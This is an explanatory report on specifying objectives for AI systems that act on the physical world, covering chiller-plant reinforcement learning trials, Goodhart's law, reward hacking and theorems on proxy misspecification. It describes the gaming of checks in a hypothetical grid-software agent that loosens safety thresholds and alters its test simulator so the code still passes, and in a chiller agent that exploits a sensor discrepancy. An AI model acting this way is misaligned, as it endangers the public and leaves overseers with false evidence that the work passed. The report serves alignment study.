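# Specifying Objective Functions for AI Systems That Act on the Physical World, from Proxy Targets to Whole-Planet Goals

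## What an objective function is and how a machine uses it

An objective function is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome or course of action. An AI system that uses one searches for the option with the largest or smallest number, depending on its design. A route planner might minimise travel time, and a grid operator's scheduling program might minimise the cost of generating tomorrow's electricity. The names vary by field. Engineers who train image classifiers minimise a "loss" or "cost", which is large when the system does badly, while those who train game-playing programs maximise a "reward". Rudner and Toner (2021) note in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that the terms are roughly equivalent.

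The choice of objective function determines what the system does, including what it does to things its designers never mentioned. This matters most when the system acts on the physical world, for example by running a cooling plant or setting a fishing quota. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have had to work on this problem. So have environmental planners, who were choosing quantities to maximise long before they had machine learning.

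### How an optimiser chooses

An optimiser is any procedure that searches for the option that scores best on an objective function. It needs a description of the present situation (the state), a list of possible actions, a model that predicts the result of each action, and a score for each predicted result. It then chooses the action with the best score.

Suppose a program controls the machinery that chills water for a building's air conditioning, and its objective is to use as little electricity as possible. Its model predicts that over the next quarter of an hour, water at 42°F will take 50 units of electricity, water at 44°F will take 46, and water at 47°F will take 41, so the program picks 47°F. If the people in the building need water no warmer than 45°F to stay comfortable, this is the wrong choice, but the program can't detect the mistake because the objective counts only electricity.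 The designers can fix this by adding a constraint, a condition that every acceptable option must meet however well it scores. With a limit of 45°F, the program discards the third setting and picks 44°F.

The model can be a set of physical equations or a neural network fitted to past data. Either can be wrong, and a wrong model will lead to bad choices even if the objective is correct. It helps to distinguish bad predictions from bad objectives because they need different fixes.

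### The same idea in reinforcement learning

Many decisions come in sequences, and an early one changes what is possible later. Cooling a building at dawn costs electricity now and saves some in the afternoon. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for problems of this kind, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. At each time step t the program, which researchers call the agent, observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a number r, the reward for that step. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy, written π, is a rule saying which action to take in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

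E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

This objective is the sum of the rewards from all the steps, each discounted according to how far off it is, averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probability. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. With γ at 1 it counts in full, and with γ at 0 the agent considers only the present step. Changing γ can change which policy is best, so it is part of the objective, although designers sometimes treat it as a technical setting. Climate economists make a similar choice when they set a yearly discount rate.

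Comparing whole policies directly would take far too long, so many methods estimate an action value, written Q(s, a). This is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The agent improves its policy by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state, just as the one-step optimiser chose the best-scoring setting, except that Q also includes expected future rewards. It then estimates Q for the improved policy and repeats the process.

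### What people want, what they write and what the system learns

People may want one thing from a system, write down another, and end up with a trained system that pursues a third. Rudner and Toner illustrate this with a robot that moves a mug. Its designers want it to put the mug in a new place within a certain time without breaking anything. They write a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and deducts points if it is slow or puts the mug in the wrong spot. The robot's behaviour may match neither what the designers wanted nor the formula they wrote.

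The true objective is what the designers or the affected people want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy objective is the measurable quantity that the system optimises in its place. Some difference between the two is normal and often harmless, since a formula that slightly undervalues speed may still rank the same path first. The difference becomes a misspecification when it changes which option ranks first. A proxy that worked well at first can also diverge from the true objective once a system optimises it hard, a tendency called Goodhart's law.

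A system can learn a goal that differs from its written objective, even when that objective is exactly right. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It can happen because training adjusts the system until it scores well on the training cases, and more than one goal can produce the same score. If every mug in training was red, a robot that heads for red things scores as well as one that heads for mugs, and the difference may not show until they meet a blue mug. Observing a system's behaviour may therefore not be enough to determine which goal it has learned.

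The rest of this report is about the gap between what people want and the objective they write down. Better training will not close this gap, because it arises even for a program that learns nothing, such as one that calculates the best fishing quota exactly from a formula.

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, treats the alignment of machines as an instance of the principal-agent problem from economics, which can arise whenever one party acts on another's behalf. A customer who orders groceries online wants fresh food, but the grocer may prefer to get rid of stock near its expiry date, and the customer isn't there to watch. LaCroix argues that the problem comes mainly from one side knowing things the other doesn't. This applies fairly well to machines. The conflict of motives applies less well, because the grocer has interests of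 his own and a simple optimiser has only its score. A decent grocer will also fill in what the customer forgot to put on the list, whereas an optimiser working from a formula has no way to supply what the formula leaves out.

### A case where the objective was easy to state

Some purposes do fit into a formula. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials by the AI laboratory DeepMind, its sister company Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. The trials took place on a university campus and in a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, a reinforcement learning agent took over the chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air in the rooms.

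The state was a set of 50 sensor measurements, taken every five minutes. The action was a set of 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. The reward was the negative of the electricity the plant used in those five minutes, so lower consumption meant a higher reward. Constraints covered comfort and safety, with 59 on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. One constraint kept the chilled water leaving the plant at or below 45°F (about 7°C).

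Every five minutes the program generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks, trained on data from the plant itself, predicted the energy use and the constrained sensor readings for each combination. The program rejected any combination likely to breach a limit, using a wider safety margin where the networks' predictions differed. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but about one time in twenty it tried one whose outcome was less certain so it could learn from the result. If no combination remained, control returned to the plant's ordinary rule-based controller, and human operators could switch the agent off at any time.

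To measure the savings, the team let the agent and the ordinary controller run the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and demand for cooling. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use building, and it kept within the sensor limits about as often as the ordinary controller did. Trane had tuned that controller beforehand, so the savings over an untuned plant might be larger. But the agent did best in cool weather and under light loads, and the trials ran between seasons, so the savings over a full year might be smaller. The figures also cover only the chiller plant. The reward didn't count the energy used by the fans that blow air through the building, which can rise when the water is warmer.

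Later trials have pointed the same way as this early result. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent run for 2,000 hours in a working data centre saved 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy without breaching any safety or operating limit. Engineers at Meta trained a similar agent in a simulator because learning on live equipment risked overheating it, according to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). Trane has since bought BrainBox AI, whose software cut energy use by nearly 15 per cent at three grocery warehouses. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) gives that figure and a plan to extend the software across more than 30 sites, but doesn't identify the method as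 reinforcement learning. The latest system from Trane Technologies (2026) uses predictive control, which forecasts how the building will behave and optimises against the forecast. Early tests showed savings of up to 19 per cent.

Predictive control and reinforcement learning are not yet widely used in industry for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), according to *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024). The paper draws on 56 field tests and estimates that either method can cut costs and emissions by 15 to 25 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still classes the work of Luo and colleagues as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout.

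Some of the published savings are also smaller than they look. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates a two-zone building in a cold week, with an optimiser controlling one zone. That zone's heating bill falls from $10.17 to $8.34, a saving of 18 per cent. But much of the heat its own system no longer supplies comes through the wall from the other zone, where the bill rises by $1.21. The whole building saves 62 cents on $40.66, or about 1.5 per cent. Of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings, 46 covered only part of a building, and none of those explicitly counted heat drawn from neighbouring zones. The chiller trials avoided this error because the agent ran the whole plant.

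Several features made the cooling objective easy to state. Electricity meters already measured the energy use that the agent was meant to reduce, and sensors covered most of what else mattered. Feedback came quickly. The agent looked only 15 minutes ahead and used no discounting (γ = 1), partly because building managers found a fixed horizon easier to understand. The owner, occupants and supplier could all accept the same comfort for less electricity. The team also kept slow decisions away from the learning agent. A hand-written rule set the number of chillers to run, and the experiment left out the order in which chillers took turns, which changes only every few weeks.

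Even here, writing down the objective took work, and most of it went into the constraints. Building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation, but nobody had ever asked them to list every one in advance. Some of the limits they supplied contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too. Luo and colleagues also found it very hard to get anyone to say how much electricity a small breach, such as half a degree of extra warmth, was worth.

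The sensors were good but not perfect, and the limits applied to their readings, which are proxies for the temperature of the water. At times the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the master sensor on the supply pipe. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the master sensor would read 45°F, which was within the rules and saved energy. If the master sensor had been the one in error, the same learning would have produced water at the wrong temperature with an acceptable reading.

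Training the neural networks introduced another, less obvious proxy, which was prediction error on past data. The ordinary controller had hardly varied its settings in that data, so the networks reached a low error by predicting from weather and load. Their forecasts barely changed when the settings did, which made them accurate but useless for choosing settings. The engineers noticed because they knew how a chiller plant behaves. They wrote tests for the relationships they expected, and in some cases accepted a higher prediction error to get networks that passed.

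### Wiener's warning and King Midas

The classic statement of the worry comes from Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts with programs that played draughts. These scored each possible move by weighing factors such as the pieces gained and the freedom to move them, then played the move with the highest total. Newer versions adjusted the weights by studying past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of this they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that a machine could act in ways its designer didn't understand without being more intelligent in general, because it could be so fast that people grasped what it was doing only after it had acted.

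Wiener gave examples of objectives that are easy to write but wrong. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible may bankrupt its owner with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles may win on points but sacrifice the nation if the rules for victory leave out what the country wants. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. He wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

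The warning applies only to a machine that acts too fast or too irrevocably for anyone to step in, a condition that is easy to miss when the line appears alone. The chiller agent didn't meet that condition, because an operator could switch it off and a mistake meant some wasted electricity or a warm afternoon. Switching off a machine would not restore a fish stock that had already collapsed.

Wiener's article uses the sorcerer's apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" as illustrations, not King Midas, who is now the usual one. Rudner and Toner take the Midas comparison from a 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the myth, Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and a god grants exactly that. Stones and branches turn to gold, but so does his food, and he cannot eat it.

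## What an optimiser does to quantities missing from its objective

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) considers an objective that depends on only k of the n variables describing a situation. A system that optimises this objective will often push the remaining variables "to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution very bad. Midas, for example, wished for gold without accounting for food.

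An optimiser compares options only by their score, so it will give up a quantity missing from its objective for any gain in that score. For example, a program might schedule a city's buses to make the average journey as short as possible, with an objective that leaves out the drivers' breaks. Each minute cut from every break shortens journeys by a few seconds, and the lost rest doesn't lower the score, so the program keeps cutting until the breaks reach a legal minimum or zero.

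Russell's "often" is needed because an optimiser pushes a variable missing from its objective to an extreme only if doing so improves a variable in the objective. The colour of the buses doesn't affect journey times, so it stays the same. Some missing variables change in ways people like. For example, buses that spend less time waiting in traffic also burn less fuel.

*Nine Things You Should Know About AI* retells an environmental example from Russell's BBC Reith Lectures. A future United Nations climate conference asks an AI system for help with ocean acidification. The people asking know about the danger of narrow objectives and allow for it, but the system finds a chemical reaction that solves the problem and uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

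This thought experiment is not evidence about what a real system would do, but it does suggest why specifying an objective carefully may not be enough. A sensible committee would probably protect fish, shipping and the budget, but it might well forget atmospheric oxygen because no earlier proposal for the oceans had put oxygen at risk. People tend to list the quantities that past options have threatened, so they may leave out quantities that are put at risk when a powerful optimiser searches through options nobody has considered.

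### Carbon and habitat on 100 hectares

An example with invented numbers makes the mechanism easier to follow. A landowner has 100 hectares to divide between plantation and native forest. Each hectare of plantation yields 10 units of carbon storage and no habitat. Each hectare of native forest yields 2 units of carbon and 4 of habitat. With x hectares of native forest, the totals are:

carbon = 1,000 − 8x

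habitat = 4x

If the objective counts only carbon, each hectare of native forest lowers the score by 8, so the best plan has none. The obvious repair is to add habitat to the score with some weight w. Turning several goals into one number like this is known as scalarisation. The score becomes:

carbon + w × habitat = 1,000 + (4w − 8)x

For any weight below 2, the bracket is negative and the best plan is still all plantation; above 2, the bracket is positive and the best plan is all native forest. At exactly 2, every division of the land scores 1,000. A landowner who wants some of each therefore can't get it by adjusting the weight.

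Multiplying the two totals gives a different answer. The product, (1,000 − 8x) × 4x, is zero when there is no native forest, peaks at 125,000 when x = 62.5, and falls to 80,000 when all the land is native forest.

| Objective | Native forest (hectares) | Carbon | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Carbon + 1.9 × habitat | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Carbon + 2.1 × habitat | 100 | 200 | 400 |
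| Carbon × habitat | 62.5 | 500 | 250 |

The product also contains a value judgement, though it looks more reasonable. It treats a 1 per cent loss of carbon as balanced by a 1 per cent gain in habitat, whatever the amounts, and the landowner may not agree. It also protects only carbon and habitat. If the plantation and the native forest took different amounts of water from a nearby stream, none of the four objectives would reflect the difference.

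The sudden flip at a weight of 2 depends on the yields being linear. If the first hectares of native forest shelter the most species and later ones add less, habitat might instead be 40 times the square root of x, which still totals 400 for 100 hectares. The area of native forest that maximises the weighted sum then rises gradually, from 6.25 hectares at a weight of 1 to 25 at a weight of 2 and the full 100 at a weight of 4. At a weight of zero the answer is still no native forest, so diminishing returns reduce the effect of a wrong weight but don't protect a quantity that the objective omits.

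### When an omission does no harm

An objective that omits habitat is incomplete, but it is misspecified only if the omission changes which plan ranks first. If the landowner in the original example would give habitat a weight of 1, the best plan is all plantation, and optimising for carbon alone selects it. If the true weight is 3, all native forest is worth 1,400 and all plantation only 1,000, so optimising for carbon alone selects a plan worth 400 less.

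Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an incomplete specification for an AI system matters only when at least one of the top-scoring options breaks the requirements people had in mind. Even then, a permission check or another safeguard may stop the system from carrying out that option.

If the proxy and the true objective use the same scale and never differ by more than ε for any available option, then the option with the best proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best option under the true objective. The proxy can overrate the selected option by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε, and the two errors add up. For example, if the proxy is never wrong by more than 10 points, the selected option's true score is at most 20 points below the best available.

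The bound holds only if the error is small for every available option, including those nobody has checked. If the true weight is 3, the carbon-only score undervalues each hectare of native forest by 12 points. Someone who checked the score only on estates with at most 5 hectares of native forest would find errors of no more than 60, but the error for an all-native estate is 1,200. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a small loss on the chosen scale does not guarantee safety if the scale leaves out a critical limit.

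### When the loss has no lower limit

Carbon storage and habitat compete for the same land. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this kind of competition in general and ask when optimising an incomplete objective must leave people worse off than before.

The model describes the world with L attributes. People's utility, a number for how good they consider a state of the world, rises when any attribute rises. A resource limit prevents all the attributes from being high at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer writes a proxy that rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest. The machine then changes the world gradually, always within the resource limit, until the proxy score is as high as possible.

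If this process settles at a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some resource. Spending that resource on an attribute in the proxy would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality of engagement.

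Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16 (the starting point is invented). As the system increases revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, utility first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement have reached 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. During the first part of the run, an observer would see the proxy and utility rise together.

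The loss stops there because, with squares in the formula, pushing an attribute below zero would use attention instead of freeing it. The paper's main theorem covers cases where the loss can continue. It requires that, for every level of utility, the states that are possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. If this condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy can push utility below any given level, provided that the floor of at least one ignored attribute is low enough. Otherwise, some incomplete proxy can keep rising while utility repeatedly returns to an acceptable level.

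Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. They assume that sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and that the resources needed to raise an attribute further never become negligible. The machine then keeps moving resources from attributes that matter at least as much as before to attributes that hardly matter any more.

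These assumptions are plausible for many goods, but the theorem doesn't cover every case:

- The floor may be tolerable. Habitat in the forest example can't go below zero, so even with a true weight of 3 the landowner loses 400 and no more. A finite loss can still be unacceptable, of course. The floor for a fish stock is zero fish.
- The trade may stay worthwhile. With straight-line yields and a true weight of 1, swapping habitat for carbon is a good bargain right up to the last hectare.
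- The attributes may help each other. The model assumes that having more of anything uses up resources. Better maintenance of a power line can reduce both outages and fires, and an optimiser that counts only outages may then reduce fires as well.
- The machine may stop early, before the losses overtake the gains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out two remedies. One is to hold every ignored attribute at its starting value, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do for attributes nobody has listed, and designers have tried to approximate it with penalties for side effects. The other is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at that point.

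In the worst case, updating doesn't help. A machine could wreck an ignored attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before anyone could respond, so the safest course would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine never wastes resources. Then each round brings an improvement as long as the machine changes the world slowly relative to human reaction time and some attributes still matter more than others. Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. The speed requirement recalls Wiener's warning.

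### Judging outcomes and judging actions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy is incomplete. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a proxy safe. Their answer applies to one kind of objective.

A consequentialist objective scores outcomes, however the system brings them about, while a deontological objective scores the actions themselves. The chiller agent had a consequentialist reward, because it scored well for using little electricity, whatever settings achieved that. A program trained to copy an experienced plant operator's settings would have a deontological one. Copying is safer in that the program stays close to what people already do, but for the same reason it is unlikely to find anything they don't know how to do. Marklund and colleagues give the example of curing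 cancer, where a designer can reward a cure without knowing how to find one. But that reward scores every route to a cure equally.

Their model has a true reward and a proxy reward, both of which score outcomes. The agent is extremely capable, knows exactly how its environment works and maximises the proxy. The designer must fix the proxy in advance, without using any knowledge of that environment, whether they write it by hand or train it on human ratings.

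### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance to distinguish a catastrophe from a disappointment. An uninformed policy acts with no information about the environment or what people want. Their example is a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there, achieving nothing and doing little harm. The "contemporary value" is the best performance such a policy can achieve, which they interpret as the value of the world before anyone deployed the AI.

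An agent with an uninformed reward is fully competent but pursues an arbitrary goal. For example, a superintelligent robot might maximise the output of a random network that scores camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce whatever images happened to score highly, and people would probably find little of value in the result. The "primordial value" is the best performance available from such an agent.

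A catastrophe is any performance below a chosen threshold between these two levels, so it need not be the worst possible outcome. An agent that deliberately minimised the true reward would usually do far more damage than one with an arbitrary goal.

The paper's practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps its present, human-managed grid. If it acts at random, it may cause minor problems, but even getting a code change accepted would take real skill. If it skilfully maximises a proxy based on the number of outages and whether the code passes regular tests in a simulator, the result is much worse. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, then alters the simulator so that the code still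 passes. It achieves an excellent score but leaves the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The company could fix this fault by forbidding changes to the thresholds and the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually rule out any single failure once they know about it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

By November, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy had moved to a different definition. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the comparison with an agent pursuing an unrelated goal as problematic. The comparison works only if such an agent would do great damage, which depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious.

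The new definition also has two reference points. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events that had nothing to do with their preferences. To pin this down, the paper uses the course of events that the shortest computer program can describe, such as one in which every state is equally likely at every step. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for some η between 0 and 1, if:

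V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

η measures how far the agent has lowered performance from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value, as a share of the gap between them. A robot that knocks over a vase lowers performance by only a tiny share of that gap. In one toy world, people on a 48-by-48 grid move steadily towards a square they like. The baseline value there is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero, so an agent that brought performance down to 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

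A second example uses the computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. A random arrangement of a billion blocks would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks, so falling to the orthogonal value means losing a city. The arrangement would also be very unlikely to contain the city that the designer hates most. The orthogonal value is therefore a better baseline for judging a careless agent than the worst possible outcome, which only a malicious agent would aim for. It is also better than the best possible outcome, the usual baseline in reinforcement learning theory, because an agent can fall well short of the best and still do good.

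The baseline is a future without the agent rather than a snapshot of the present, which helps in environmental uses. A fishery manager who slows a stock's decline does better than the baseline even though the stock is still shrinking. But the definition makes sense only where the baseline is above the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic cases and show that it can fail in contrived ones.

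### How much a designer would have to specify

The central theorem of the March paper gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences that a safe proxy must contain. It measures that information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If average performance is to reach the threshold V, then:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

D = V log₂(V/B) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − B))

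B represents the level a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would reach. It equals the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of performance under such a goal. D measures how far the threshold is above B, and it grows as B approaches zero. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. In the formula, p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

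With a threshold of 0.5 and B at 0.01, the first part of D is 0.5 × log₂(50), or 2.82, and the second is 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or −0.49, so D is about 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has one chance in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

Dividing by p has this effect because the designer must commit to a proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the agent can reach. Describing one safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the designer needs a second choice, a third and so on. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer must list about a million to expect one that the agent can reach.

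Attainability matters much more here than the quality of the arbitrary goal. Cutting B by a factor of a hundred, to 0.0001, raises D only from 2.3 to 5.6 bits, while the same cut in attainability makes the total a hundred times larger.

2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger totals in practice. For the grid agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures probably overstate the requirement, because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe in full. If B were as low as one in a trillion, D would still be only about 19 bits. So attainability generally has to be extremely low for the total to be prohibitive.

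### The independence assumption

The theorem assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the reward of every other. Learning that people would hate a 50-hour blackout would then reveal nothing about whether they would hate a 51-hour one. Human preferences are obviously not like this. If they were, neither hand-written formulas nor training on examples could work. A single rule such as "keep the hospitals supplied" covers an enormous number of outcomes.

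Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a partial answer. They sort outcomes into groups, giving every outcome in a group the same reward and different groups independent rewards. A second theorem gives the same formula, except that p is now the chance of reaching the most attainable group. They argue that this needn't be much higher than the chance of reaching a single outcome. In a world without randomness, an outcome is either attainable or not. If similar outcomes are attainable together, each group is attainable as a whole or not at all, and p doesn't change.

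The argument depends heavily on that last condition. The group of futures in which the grid runs safely all winter includes vast numbers of records that differ only in the timing of a log entry or the wording of an engineer's request. Many of them will never be possible, but the agent needs to reach only one. If it has an even chance of reaching at least one, p is 0.5 and the minimum drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than five. How much a designer must specify therefore depends on whether people's values divide outcomes into a few broad groups or many narrow ones, which the theorem does not determine. Marklund and colleagues leave fuller treatments of generalisation to later work.

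The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are independent of what is attainable. The November paper gives a reason to doubt this. Humans evolved on Earth, so it is no coincidence that they want oxygen and the Earth has it. Where preferences have adapted to the world in this way, attainable outcomes may be better than average, and the theorem doesn't apply as it stands.

The systems companies deploy also differ from the ideal agent in the theorem. Developers often train a system with reinforcement learning, stop early and then freeze it, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of which conditions make such a system safe. Their result is best read as a warning about combining a fixed objective that scores only outcomes with an extremely capable optimiser and values that don't generalise easily.

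### Goldilocks' Law

The March paper has a more hopeful result about weaker optimisation, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. For any number of bits above zero, there is a proxy containing that many bits and a level of optimisation pressure that together do better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out to be better than others.

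Optimisation pressure, written λ (lambda), sets how far the agent may move away from those uninformed policies. When λ is zero, the agent picks among them at random. Each policy's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(λ × proxy score), so the agent favours policies with higher proxy scores as λ rises. The proof concerns values of λ just above zero. If the proxy is the true reward, scaled down and mixed with random noise, this small amount of pressure improves true performance on average.

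A hypothetical example illustrates both halves of the law. There are 1,000 plans, all equally likely at the start. 499 are mediocre, with a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0, and 500 are good, with a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 1. The last plan has a true value of 0 but a proxy score of 3, because it exploits a flaw in the proxy.

| Pressure (λ) | Chance of the flawed plan | Average proxy score | Average true value |
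|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.84 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 98% | 2.96 | 0.01 |

Mild optimisation pressure helps because it mostly shifts probability from mediocre plans to good ones, whereas strong pressure selects the single plan with the highest score.

According to Marklund and colleagues, developers already limit optimisation pressure by penalising a language model for moving too far from the model they started with, or by stopping training early. Both methods give up some of what a more capable system could have achieved, so Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning people's preferences after deployment instead.

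Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a useful level of pressure exists but doesn't show how to find it, and the gain may be small. The proxy score doesn't help, since it rises with every row of the example's table. Designers need a separate check on true performance, such as an engineer's inspection of the grid software. Such a check may be too slow and expensive to use as an objective, but doing it occasionally could still show when to stop optimising.

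## How a useful proxy stops tracking the goal

People usually choose a proxy because, among the options they have already tried, those with higher proxy scores have also been better. Goodhart's law is that this relationship tends to break down once someone starts choosing options for their score. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One cause is that the proxy leaves out something people value, but a proxy can also fail when it leaves out nothing important.

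### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law. A company choosing sites for wind turbines could run into all four.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose the company measures the wind at several hundred sites for a year and picks the site with the highest reading. That site is probably windy, but its year was probably also windier than usual. If true average speeds vary around 7 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a year's reading has a standard deviation of 0.5 (both normally distributed), a site that reads 9 has an expected true speed of only 8.6. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this shortfall as unavoidable with any inexact measure. But the company can calculate it, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019)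 calls this the form that seems easiest to beat. The calculation can also change which site the company picks. A site with only a few months of data, and an error with a standard deviation of 1, might read 9.2, but its expected true speed is 8.1, so the site that reads 9 is the better choice.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a range where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Near the ground, wind speed generally rises with height, but the pattern changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A program that learned the pattern from 100-metre masts might choose a badly wrong height for a tethered turbine, even if every mast reading was accurate.

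Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and ignores the windmills' own effect on the wind. Once an area has enough windmills, the model's figures for it are wrong, even though they were correct before anyone built there.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. If the company pays landowners according to the wind readings from their land, the landowners have a reason to put the mast on the one exposed knoll. Manheim and Garrabrant call incentive failures like this "cobra effects". The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

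*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional form has little to do with the original law. The second objection has some force, because if every site's reading is equally accurate, the site with the highest reading is still the best choice, even though the company gets less wind than it hoped for. The other mechanisms can lead the company to choose the wrong site.

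### Which proxies are hackable

A designer would like to know whether any imperfect proxy is immune to these failures. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal answer. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected total under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which:

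J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of those two rooms, and skipping the kitchen loses at most one point, so the owner is never worse off.

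This protection disappears if the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise does nothing, its expected score is 0.1 both on the proxy and for the owner. If it cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the random plan higher, although the kitchen plan is better for the owner.

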